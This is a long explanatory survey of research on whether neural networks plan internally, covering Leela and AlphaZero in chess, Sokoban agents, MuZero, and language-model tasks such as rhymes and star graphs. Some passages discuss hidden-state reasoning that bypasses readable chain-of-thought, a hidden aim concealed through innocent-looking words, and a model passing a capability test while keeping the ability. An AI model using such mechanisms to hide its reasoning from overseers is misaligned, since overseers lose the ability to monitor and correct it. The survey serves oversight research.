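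*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) adds a little to the doubts. It examines a different network, Maia-3, which imitates human players at a rating given as input. Raising that rating from 700 to 2500 made the network rely more on its later layers. If the later layers were needed for looking further ahead, this shift should be largest in puzzles with long solutions. But its size did not clearly differ between checkmates in one, two and three moves, and it was larger for knight forks (attacks on two pieces at once) than for any of those checkmates. Maia-3 has only eight layers and copies human mistakes, so this is weak evidence about Leela.

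### Planning in Sokoban

The evidence for learned planning is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a maze onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to play by rewarding it, without giving it the rules or a search program. The network, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is recurrent, so it carries internal numbers over from one step to the next. For each input, the main version runs its three layers three times and then chooses a move.

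Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior because, they argued, a definition based on inner workings would exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. In their view, a planner should cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from little data and do better with more time to think. The DRC solved 99% of new Sokoban levels after a billion training steps. An ordinary network without recurrence solved 96%, and three networks with built-in planning structures solved between 56% and 84%. The DRC also learned quickly, reaching 80% after 20 million steps, compared with 14% for the ordinary network. Extra thinking time improved its results too, although it might also help a network that relies on a clever set of habits.

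Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a DRC agent to find out. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. Their test has three parts:

1. **Probe for the ingredients of a plan.** For every square, the researchers trained probes to predict from which side the agent would next enter it, and in which direction it would next push a box off it. Probes that read the agent's activations did far better than probes that read only the board.
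2. **Watch plans form.** The researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows mostly joined into paths from boxes to targets.
3. **Check that behavior depends on the plan.** When the researchers altered the plan inside the network, the agent usually followed the altered version.

The drawings also show the agent building paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Bush and colleagues compare this with parallel bidirectional search, in which a program works from both ends of a problem until the two sides meet. In some levels, the agent drew a short route, dropped it when it turned out to be blocked, and found a longer one. These examples, which the researchers inspected by eye, are the main evidence that the agent evaluates its plans.

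To measure the benefit of thinking time, they made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level. This let it run its layers 15 more times, and the plans read by the probes became steadily more accurate. Among copies of the agent saved during training, those with more readable plans tended to solve more additional levels when given time to think. This connects the gain in performance to the plans themselves, which Guez and colleagues could not do from behavior alone.

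### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another DRC network. The network stores 96 numbers for each square, and most of them have a simple meaning. For example, a high value for one of them means "push a box right from here". The researchers could therefore read the plan from the activations without a probe.

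The network builds a path in several steps:

1. It marks likely moves next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. Fixed sets of weights extend each path by one square, forward from a box or backward from a target. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so a path normally turns only when it can't go straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the path.
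4. The same weights carry the negative values back along a blocked path. This erases its last few steps and lets another route develop.
5. Where two paths conflict, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network relies on these stored paths. Of the 96 numbers, 59 describe paths. When they stopped the network from carrying those 59 over between steps, its success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same with the other 37 reduced the success rate by only 10.5%. The researchers found the same kind of weights in four more networks that they trained separately.

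This comes much closer to search than anything found so far in Leela. The network extends paths step by step, drops those that fail, and selects between those that conflict. It still differs from MCTS because a losing path fades without leaving a visit count or average value that someone could look up afterwards.

### Why recurrence matters

The Sokoban result doesn't transfer directly to transformers. A DRC reuses the same weights, so training only has to find the rule "extend the path by one square" once, and the network can then apply it as often as time allows. It runs nine layers in a row for each move and keeps its unfinished plan for the next one, so standing still for five steps gives it another 45 layers of computation.

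Leela's network has 15 layers with different weights, and each runs once per move, so it would have to learn a similar rule separately in several layers. Another commenter on Jenner's post suspected that this makes deep look-ahead hard to learn, and that it explains why the ChessBench networks gained little from more than eight layers. Leela's network also can't benefit from waiting, because the same board always gives the same output, so the thinking-time test that worked well in Sokoban can't be run on it.

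However, recurrence may not be necessary for shallow planning. The ordinary network that Guez and colleagues tested solved 96% of the levels, and Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent of that type. But Sokoban has no opponent, and its targets are visible from the start, so a network can work backward from them. In chess, the winning position is not known in advance, and the opponent tries to prevent it.

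A single forward pass of a standard language model resembles Leela's, so we can reasonably expect it to combine short look-ahead with many learned patterns. A language model with recurrent depth would be more like the Sokoban agent.

### How useful this is for safety

Jenner considers his results scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety". The classic worry about learned search concerns a network that stores its goal in one place and can search for ways to achieve whatever goal is there. He didn't look for such a goal in Leela and thinks it very unlikely that one exists. The network could search for good chess moves with methods that work only in chess, without representing "win the game" anywhere.

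A commenter thought Jenner was underrating the work, because researchers who could read the future actions that justify an AI's current action might detect a planned takeover without finding the AI's goal. Jenner agreed that this made finding the goal less important, but gave reasons the method might not extend that far. Chess favors look-ahead unusually strongly, and its positions and moves are easy to define. His team also knew the right line in every puzzle and could train the probe on it, whereas nobody may know the true reason for an AI's action in the real world. He said that even for Leela, his team couldn't tell from its results whether the network was trying to win or pursuing something that usually goes along with winning.

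These are good reasons not to treat the 92% probe as a prototype plan detector. Some of them don't apply to the Sokoban work, because its probes were trained on the agent's later actions and needed no outside knowledge of the correct solution. But the plans in Sokoban consist of moves in four directions on a small grid. Jenner told Filan that planning in language models might look quite different, and that similar work on them would be much harder but closer to what matters.

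### What would settle whether a network searches

The disagreement is about combinations absent from a network's training, so the best test would control the training data. The commenter who proposed the pattern account suggested training a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced checkmate. One type of checkmate would be left out of the checkmate training but kept in the move training. If the network looks ahead, it could follow its own predicted moves to the end and recognize the checkmate. If it relies on patterns, it should fail. Jenner expected it to succeed on a narrow type of checkmate either way, because both predictions would share most of the network, but was less sure about a broad type.

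A stricter version would leave the combination out of all the training data. Researchers could train two networks on the public ChessBench positions, removing every position that contains a certain sacrifice from one network's data but keeping positions that teach each move of the sacrifice separately. If both networks then found the sacrifice about equally often, the one that had never seen it must be putting it together from its parts. The test should include positions where the sacrifice almost works but a distant piece spoils it, because otherwise a network that had learned only a broad pattern could pass. Cruz suggests a related test with slightly changed rules.

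Success would show that the network looks ahead, but showing that it searches would require a larger version of Jenner's unpublished test. Researchers would collect thousands of positions with two winning lines and a third that only draws, then block first one winning line and then both inside the network. If the network compares lines by their results, its value estimate should stay high after the first block and fall to about a draw after the second, when it should also choose the drawing move.

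## How far language models plan before they write anything

Jenner and colleagues could look for particular future moves inside Leela because they already knew the winning line of every puzzle. A story has no single correct continuation, so when a language model writes one, it is harder to tell a plan inside the model from a good guess about what usually comes next. Researchers therefore use small tasks in which one later word, or one distant point in a diagram, determines what the model should write now.

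### What counts as an unwritten plan

The easiest way to test for planning is to decode future text from a model's activations. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, count a model as planning if this works. They decoded text from the activations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model at the break between two paragraphs and compared it with the paragraph the model wrote next. The better of their two decoders produced text with a similarity of 0.55 to the real paragraph. Text generated without any context scored 0.20, a continuation from only the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50, and a fresh continuation from the full context scored 0.82.

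Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reject this definition because a future word can be predictable without any planning. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably read later numbers from its activations, but the task requires no plan. They set two conditions instead:

- **Forward planning.** The model has an internal representation of a later word, and this representation causes the model to write that word.
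- **Backward planning.** The same representation causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for the later one.

When a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", it may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. That would be forward planning. But "is" comes next whatever the capital is called, so the representation probably doesn't affect that word, as it would in backward planning. Backward planning is more worrying for oversight, because a model with a hidden aim would have to choose many innocent-looking words to suit that aim.

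### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The obvious continuation is "an accountant", but the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun.

Only the 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. The two smallest models always wrote "a", and the two in between improved with size. The smaller models made these mistakes even though they could find the later word. In a similar task about dogs that leave, models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog remained, but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

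To find out how the larger model does it, the researchers broke its activations into features, much as Lin and colleagues did with Leela. In the accountant sentence, the mechanism has three steps:

1. The description activates features that represent "accountant".
2. These features activate others that promote the articles "a" and "an".
3. The second group raises the probability of "an".

When Hanna and Ameisen set the accountant features to zero, the model became less likely to write "an". In sentences where a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying the corresponding features by five made "an" much more likely. This worked even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism. In sentences that needed "a", the changes had almost no effect, presumably because the models write "a" by default.

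The accountant features appear to promote "an" mostly through intermediate features. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all other features, so that only the direct effect could remain, it was much weaker. They also argue against the explanation that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, because the model also plans in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is a much less plausible unit. This is reasonable evidence of backward planning, but the plan reaches only one word beyond the next word.

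### Rhyming couplets

Hanna and Ameisen describe the best-known evidence of longer plans, a 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found a feature for "rabbit" that controlled the rhyme. When they intervened on the planned word, the model changed the end of the line and the words leading up to it, so it met both conditions.

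Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behavior in Qwen-3, using 985 opening lines. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of the couplets with a perfect rhyme. The researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened the features for a different sound. The model switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which shows forward planning.

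To test for backward planning, researchers removed the last word of the second line and had the model fill it in while they kept steering the model towards the new rhyme. If the model had built its line around that rhyme, the rhyme should have been easier to complete in the new line than in the original one, but there was hardly any difference. The rhyme seems to have little influence on most of the second line. Near the end, the model's attention heads carry over the rhyme sound from the first line. In a few couplets, the larger models planned a short phrase, such as "in the night", but they rarely planned a whole line.

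Ma and Rui (*Where's the Plan?*, 2026) studied where in the text a model stores the rhyme it plans to use. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, before the second line had begun. They then used activation patching, as Jenner and colleagues had done with chess squares. They ran a model on a line ending in "fright", but replaced its activations at the line break with those from a line ending in "fear". If the plan is stored at the line break, the model should now rhyme with "fear".

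Patching the best layer at the line break made Gemma-3-27B switch to the new rhyme in 63% of attempts. The other models almost never switched, including Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, in which the probe had worked well. In those two, patching changed the rhyme only at the word "fright". Both models apparently keep using that word throughout the second line, and the copy of the rhyme at the line break has no effect. A researcher who relied on the probe would have concluded that all three models plan the rhyme.

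In Gemma, the information moves from the last word to the line break around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this movement to five attention heads, which reproduced about 90% of the effect of patching the entire line break. The 63% is uncertain (interval 48% to 78%) because they used only five pairs of prompts. However, a second method with much more data showed the same contrast between the models. Size alone can't explain the contrast, because the Llama model is more than twice as big as Gemma. Ma and Rui also counted only whether the rhyme changed, so their result establishes forward planning in Gemma, but not whether Gemma builds the line towards the rhyme. Of the models in these three studies, only Claude 3.5 Haiku has clearly done both across a whole line.

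Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining puts little pressure on models to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" during pretraining, it still continues from the correct "an" in the training text. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistake, which may create more pressure to plan. Nobody has tested this explanation on the couplets. Reasoning models get a lot of reinforcement learning, but they can also respond to the pressure by writing their plans down.

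### A puzzle that requires several steps

Rhymes show whether a model plans, but they are a poor measure of how many steps it can work through. Xu and colleagues measured this with the branching diagrams from their experiment on written reasoning, which they call star graphs. A small one looks like this:

```
      2 --- 9 --- 4
     /
    7 --- 5 --- 1 --- 8
     \
      3 --- 6 --- 10
```

All three branches have three points, although the middle one is drawn longer. Instead of the picture, the model receives the connections in random order (1–8, 7–3, 9–4, 7–5, 6–10, 2–9, 5–1, 7–2, 3–6), followed by the center, 7, and the target, 8. It has to name the first point after 7 on the path to 8, which is 5.

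The model can't work out the answer from the points near the center, 7. Points 2, 5 and 3 are all connected to 7, each appears exactly twice in the list, and each begins a branch of the same length. The numbers are random, so they don't help either. The model has to trace the path from 8 to 1, then to 5, then to the center. A model that stops halfway can only guess, and will be right a third of the time.

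Xu and colleagues trained each model on branches of a single length and showed it only the correct answers, without the steps. They also tested GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026 that they could not train, by putting solved examples in its prompt and switching off its written reasoning.

| Model | Preparation | Longest branches |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
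| GPT-4o (August 2024) and Qwen3-32B (2025) | Further training on this task | 5 steps |
| Best of the further-trained models | Trained on 5 steps, tested on longer branches | 8 steps |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Examples in the prompt | 7 steps |
| Models that write the path backwards | Trained on the written steps | 20 steps, the longest tried |

The numbers in the table describe different levels of success. GPT-4o solved five-step puzzles almost perfectly for most numbers of branches. Qwen3-32B did so with four or five branches, but only guessed with two, three or ten. The entries of seven and eight steps mean only that a model did better than guessing. Even at six steps, GPT-5.4 was right about 83% of the time with two branches and 42% with ten.

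Model size helped much more with the number of branches than with their length. The tiny transformer failed on ten branches even when they were three steps long, while every larger model that Xu and colleagues trained solved them. But GPT-4o could handle only two more steps than the tiny transformer, and giving the tiny transformer 16 or 32 layers instead of 8 didn't increase the number of steps it could handle.

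These depths resemble Leela's, whose look-ahead fades around the seventh move, but the comparison is loose. A step in a star graph only requires finding a point's neighbor, while a chess move changes the position and allows many replies. The puzzle also doesn't require a model to compare alternatives. When the tiny transformer succeeded with three or more branches, its attention was concentrated on the path back from the target, so it was probably following that path instead of searching every branch.

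### Discovering a strategy and carrying it out

The models could carry out longer calculations than they could learn from scratch. Those trained directly on branches of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but those trained on five-step branches could solve some puzzles of the longer lengths.

The difficulty is that training has nothing to reinforce until the network happens to trace the whole branch. On a five-step branch, a network that traces only two steps back from the target gets no more answers right than one that guesses. Similarly, DeepSeek's small models solved competition mathematics problems too rarely to learn.

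Saparov and colleagues (2025), whose work Xu and colleagues discuss, avoided this by mixing short problems with long ones. A short problem rewards a short trace, and each longer problem needs only one more repetition of the same step. Small transformers trained this way planned almost perfectly over at least 15 steps in a single forward pass, so the architecture doesn't prevent planning at these lengths.

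*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a theoretical paper, shows that a transformer can determine whether two points in a graph are connected if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. Under standard assumptions, a fixed number of layers can't do this for inputs of every length. Logarithmic growth can be enough because the distance covered can double each round. Connections one link long can be combined into connections two links long, then four, eight and sixteen, so four rounds of doubling reach as far as sixteen single steps. The paper proves that a transformer could do this, but not that training would produce one that does.

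It isn't obvious which result better describes a commercial language model. Xu and colleagues trained on one length at a time to isolate discovery, but real training data contain easy and hard examples of the same skill, as the mixed training did. However, GPT-5.4 had already learned from such data and still got no further than seven steps. The ceiling seems real for the models tested, but it depends on their training, so a developer could raise it without changing the architecture, perhaps unintentionally.

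Xu and colleagues extended how far a tiny transformer could plan without writing by teaching it to write out its steps and then gradually removing the written steps from its training. It then solved six-step puzzles with two branches without writing anything, twice the length it had managed before, though the method did not fully extend to more complicated graphs. Sheffield and colleagues point out that moving written steps into a forward pass in this way does not change a model's opaque serial depth, since the layers are the same. The measure therefore does not detect when a model learns to use its existing depth better.

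### Retrieval or planning

Some researchers doubt that language models plan at all. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning, and his colleagues have argued that the models mostly retrieve and adapt solutions from their training data. In a 2023 study, his group tested language models on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. Xu and colleagues note that a model can make some progress on Blocksworld puzzles with shallow rules of thumb, so correct answers there wouldn't refute the skeptics.

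Star graphs are a better test because the numbers and connections are new each time, so GPT-4o can't have retrieved the answers to the five-step puzzles. Even if it was applying a learned procedure, doing that step by step on a new case to choose a first move is a large part of what people mean by planning.

The retrieval account fits the evidence from ordinary language better. Hanna and Ameisen chose tasks that the models had probably met often in pretraining, because models tend to be stronger on those. Even so, the Qwen-3 models planned for "an accountant" but mostly not for couplets. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with cases that are common and useful for prediction. A model with a general planning ability would plan more consistently across these tasks.

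The 2023 study also came before reasoning models, which can write out a sequence of steps and check it. Once Xu and colleagues had taught the models what to write, writing removed the depth limit on star graphs. It is therefore hard to maintain that language models can't plan when they have room to write, although Lu and colleagues found that the reasoning models of 2025 often explored unsystematically. It remains plausible that a model answering immediately relies mostly on familiar patterns and a few steps of calculation.

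### Reasoning in hidden states

An ordinary transformer feeds only its chosen token back to its first layer, but some newer designs also feed back activations. In 2024, Meta's COCONUT fed back activations instead of writing tokens.

*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, at each step, combines the token it has just written with the final activations that produced it and feeds the result into the first layer. Unfinished calculations can then pass through all the layers again without appearing in the text.

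The main obstacle is training, because an ordinary transformer trains on all the positions in a text at once, but here each position needs the result from the one before. The researchers approximate this by running the whole text through the network two or three times, each time shifting the previous run's activations one position along. They do this only late in training. When they used at most two runs, the feedback became unstable when they continued it for longer. Using three runs in 3% of the training batches kept it stable.

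The models tested have 1 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models. With extra passes over the prompt, they matched ordinary models trained on twice as much text, and the feedback adds less than 1% to the computation for each token. Their chains of thought were also often shorter. The researchers expected this because the model can keep intermediate results in its activations. Developers would thus have a financial reason to adopt a design that makes the written reasoning less complete.

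Wang, Cai and colleagues say their design doesn't increase the order of serial depth during generation, while Sheffield and colleagues consider it one of the most concerning designs for oversight. Both can be right. A thousand tokens allow about a thousand consecutive passes through the layers, both in this design and in an ordinary transformer. But the path from one pass back to the bottom layer of the next runs through a readable token in an ordinary transformer, while in the new design it can run through activations that nobody can read.

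Sheffield and colleagues give an approximate formula for the opaque serial depth of a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L · (4 · log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers represent each token within a layer), and S is the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of about 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the width adds only 240. If the same model passed its activations back for 1,000 tokens, its depth would be about 5 million.

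No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on this measure, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Kimi K3 is a partial exception because its design gives it more depth per layer than most models, which Sheffield and colleagues find somewhat concerning.

A looped transformer, or one with recurrent depth, is a less drastic change. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that looping doesn't by itself suppress a written chain of thought. It adds hidden computation before each token, as a larger model would, and may reduce the number of tokens the model needs to write. He also cautions that the reports of looping in GPT-6 Astra may be based on a misunderstanding. OpenAI has given an assurance that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but Astra could still be considerably deeper than the models just before it. Sheffield and colleagues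 think those models were plausibly somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as them.

One informal experiment suggests that Astra can do much more without writing than its predecessors could. In *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, Baert (2026) gave OpenAI's models long chains of arithmetic and required an immediate answer. A chain might start with a = 8, b = 9, c = 2 and d = 3, and continue with b = b − d, d = a + 1, b = b − c and c = d − b. After these four steps c is 5, but a model can't work that out without the intermediate values. Baert measured how many steps each model could handle half the time. Astra managed about four times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best, and seven times as many as GPT-4.

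Baert then noticed that Astra could sometimes predict the result of a long chain from statistical regularities, without doing every step. On new versions of the problems designed to prevent this, all the models did worse, but Astra still managed about three times as many steps as the others. The experiment is one person's work and covers only OpenAI's models, because Anthropic's systems blocked the requests. It also tests arithmetic in which the prompt supplies every step, so the model has nothing to choose. Being able to track many steps would help a model plan, but it doesn't show that the model can find a plan.

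Baert proposes that Astra might share stored results between loops. If the first loop for one token can use a result from the sixth loop for the previous token, a hidden calculation can continue from token to token, and its depth grows with the length of the text. A commenter replied that this would make OpenAI's statements about Astra's depth close to lies. The results of Xu and colleagues suggest a simpler possibility, that better training taught Astra to use a similar depth more fully. OpenAI could narrow the possibilities by stating whether its figure covers the computation for one token or for a whole answer.

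## Whether the visible plan explains the action

A supervisor who reads a system's plan needs to know whether that plan determined the action. It helps to ask why the system chose the action, why it didn't choose a particular alternative, and what would have changed its choice. The supervisor can answer most of these questions from an engine's search log. But a sensible plan found in a network without a search program, or in a language model's chain of thought, may have had little to do with the decision.

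### What a search tree shows and hides

An engine's visit counts fully explain its choice of move, and recalculating them with different network outputs shows what would change that choice. In the earlier worked example, the engine played move B after eight visits. If the network had returned 0 for B instead of 0.5, the visits would have split 6, 2 and 0, and the engine would have played A.

In a real game, the log also records the moves that led to each value. If an engine avoids capturing a pawn because the capture would lose a rook three moves later, a person can find that line in the log and play it out on a board.

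However, the log doesn't show why the network assigned its priors and values. A reader can't tell from it why move C had a prior of only 0.1, or whether a value of 0.5 reflects an exposed king or a strong pawn.

The network may rate positions partly by using concepts familiar to human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately estimate many of these concepts from the trained network's activations, even though AlphaZero was trained without human games. This doesn't prove that the network uses the concepts to rate positions.

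A complete log is also far too long to read. AlphaZero searches 80,000 positions a second, or 4.8 million a minute. To explain a move, someone has to pick out the few lines of play that matter and work out why some are better than others.

### Learning from the lines that AlphaZero rejected

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) automated that work in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. For a given position, they took the line that AlphaZero's search preferred and a line it rated worse, and ran the positions from both through the network. They then looked for a weighted sum of the network's activations that was higher along the preferred line than along the rejected one at every step. The method favors sums that use few activations.

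Each such sum is a candidate concept. It might measure how active White's pieces are, if AlphaZero chose the line that made them more active. The researchers also allowed for plans that avoid something, for which the sum must be lower along the preferred line. They ignored pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because AlphaZero's choice between them may have been arbitrary.

Most candidate concepts were useless or already known, so the researchers filtered them twice. First, they checked whether each concept could be taught. They took an earlier, weaker copy of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the finished version on positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Then they kept only the concepts that AlphaZero's own games captured better than human games did, which removed 27.1% of the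 remainder.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. In total, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its lines and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, although one only went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

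Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right. The study had only four participants, and some puzzles may have been harder than others. Studying AlphaZero's lines may also have prompted the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general, without teaching them the particular concepts.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put White's bishop on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked a black pawn to advance to h6, and then retreated it to e3. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for less valuable pieces. This leaves White ahead if the black pawn is on h6, but lost if it isn't. A person who follows the line can therefore see why AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 first and that this choice depended on the pawn.

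The concept behind the move is much harder to state. Schut and colleagues describe it loosely as using the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, and admit that it isn't clear exactly what its puzzles have in common. Their filters test whether a concept is useful to a student and new to people, but not whether AlphaZero chose its move because of that concept. Testing that would require changing the activations and observing what AlphaZero plays.

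### MuZero's tree of hidden states

Everything above relies on the tree containing real chess positions. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, has a tree without them. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, wanted an engine that could plan without knowing the rules, because most real problems don't come with any. They replaced the rules with three learned functions:

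- **Representation** turns the current board or video-game screen into a list of numbers, called a hidden state.
- **Dynamics** takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- **Prediction** takes a hidden state and produces a policy and a value, like AlphaZero's network.

The search program still counts visits, averages values and plays real moves, but it extends the tree by calling the dynamics function instead of applying the rules. To examine a line of six moves, it turns the current board into numbers once and then updates those numbers six times, without constructing the resulting positions on a board.

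Training replays recorded games five moves at a time. At each step, the predicted policy should match the search's visit shares, the predicted value the eventual result, and the predicted reward the reward in the game. Nothing else is required, so a hidden state doesn't have to correspond to the real position or contain enough information to reconstruct it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls such a model value-equivalent, because it preserves what matters for choosing good moves and may discard the rest.

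Searching with a learned model instead of the game's rules removes three guarantees that AlphaZero had. The state the model predicts after a move may not match the position that the move produces. The program checks the legality of moves only at the root, so deeper lines can contain illegal ones, though the network learns to give these little probability because they never occur in its training games. The search can also continue past the end of the game, where the network has to keep predicting the same result.

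MuZero, which searches with a learned model instead of the real rules, matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go. In Go, it also played about as well as a search that used the real rules when both had about a hundred times as much search time as in training.

MuZero's log is much less informative than AlphaZero's. Suppose a search recommends a move because a line of six moves ends with a value of 0.8, and the move turns out to be a blunder. With AlphaZero, anyone can set up the final position from the log and see that the network gave it the wrong value. With MuZero, the network may have given the position the wrong value, or the hidden state may no longer reflect the capture of a rook on the third move, and the log looks the same in both cases. In chess, one can at least replay the six moves on a real board and compare, but this isn't possible for a planner whose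 task has no known rules.

The hidden states may also contain more than positions. MuZero outplayed AlphaZero at Go even though it used a smaller network for each position in the tree. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that it may store intermediate calculations in the hidden states, so that each step along a line adds to its analysis of the position. If so, part of the planning happens in the hidden states passed from one node to the next, as in the language models that feed their activations back to the first layer.

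Researchers have made MuZero's hidden states partly readable. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) finds that, in a simple task where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the hidden states group situations by how closely they follow one another in play. In this task, that also groups situations with similar values. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues also trained MuZero to reconstruct the board or screen from its hidden states. The dynamics function learned better states in 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row) than in three Atari video games, and the search could correct some of its inaccuracies.

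These results apply to a version of MuZero with additional training for readability, not to the original. They suggest that a developer can train a network to produce a readable tree, but the reconstruction is then another output of the network and can be wrong.

### Forgotten puzzles

Leela's policy network uses no search tree when it plays alone. Earlier work found look-ahead inside the network. Sandmann and colleagues tested how far this look-ahead explains the network's moves by studying puzzles it gets wrong.

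The logit lens sends each layer's activations straight to the output stage, which gives a preferred move for each layer. Judged by these moves, the network plays at an Elo rating of about 990 after its sixth layer, 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 after the fifteenth and last, so the last layers contribute much of its playing strength.

In some puzzles, the network's later layers replace a winning move that a middle layer had ranked first with a worse one. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them using the filters from the original look-ahead study, which select positions that are hard to solve without calculating. The same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, so forgetting is not rare. In all 8,648 forgotten puzzles, the network would have found the rest of the winning line if someone had played the first move for it.

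The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles. The right move is usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3% of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. About 45.6% of the puzzles end in checkmate, and around half of those take only two moves. In 97.0% of the puzzles, however, the network's value output is higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move the policy chose.

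A skeptic could say that the middle layers were lucky. There are many of them, they play like weak amateurs, and a player who likes checks and captures will stumble on some sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles:

- **Patching.** The square where the player's second move lands still had an unusually large effect on the network's choice.
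- **Cutting one attention weight.** The weight that carries information from that square back to the first move's square mattered more than the head's other 4,095 weights together in 61.6% of puzzles.
- **Probing.** A probe could read the player's second move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in the puzzles that the network solved.

Look-ahead therefore works in these positions and raises the probability of the right move, but not enough to make it the top choice. In one puzzle, cutting the single weight lowered that probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention step, and the final stage of that layer displaced it.

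### Why the network plays safe

To find out what displaced the right move, the researchers measured how each layer's preferred moves would change the position, using an older Stockfish version's formulas for factors such as king safety and threats. Early and middle layers favored moves that create threats, while later layers gave increasing weight to protecting the model's king and reducing the opponent's threats.

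That is only a correlation, so they tested it by steering the network. Using positions from ordinary games, they calculated which change in the activations would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. They then added this change to the activations of the next-to-last layer while the network was solving puzzles. With the change, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Changes in random directions helped much less.

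On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering made the network solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved. The steering is crude, about half as large as a typical activation. With it, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in which no layer had found the right move, where there was no forgotten solution to recover. Steering seems to make the network play more boldly in general, which helps on puzzles. The 71.7% is therefore good evidence that caution is a cause of the forgetting, but it overestimates how many solutions caution alone suppressed.

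Leela's policy is trained to match a search, not to solve puzzles. In these positions, though, the training search gives the right move nearly all its visits, so the network departs from its objective. Its next-to-last layer comes closer to that objective than its final output does in 77.5% of the puzzles. Presumably caution helps in ordinary games, and the network also applies it in rare positions where it's a mistake.

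With enough search at play time, the complete engine finds the solutions that its policy had lost, but it needs more search than it would with priors from the next-to-last layer. On puzzles that the network already solves, priors from the final layer reduce the search needed.

### From an algorithm to a prediction

In thousands of puzzles, Leela does not play a checkmate that a researcher could read in its activations. Finding an algorithm such as look-ahead in a network is not enough to predict what the network will do, because other influences also affect its output. To predict Leela's moves reliably, researchers would need to know how strong those influences are and in which positions they override the look-ahead.

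The network's wrong answers also don't show that it can't find the right ones, since changing its activations or searching for longer produces many of them. Similarly, a language model that fails a test for a dangerous ability may still have that ability and could show it under different circumstances.

Sandmann and colleagues saw forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but did their causal experiments on only one. They also don't know in detail how the network implements its caution. They say it is an open question whether anything similar happens when a language model works through a mathematical problem.

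### How faithful written reasoning is

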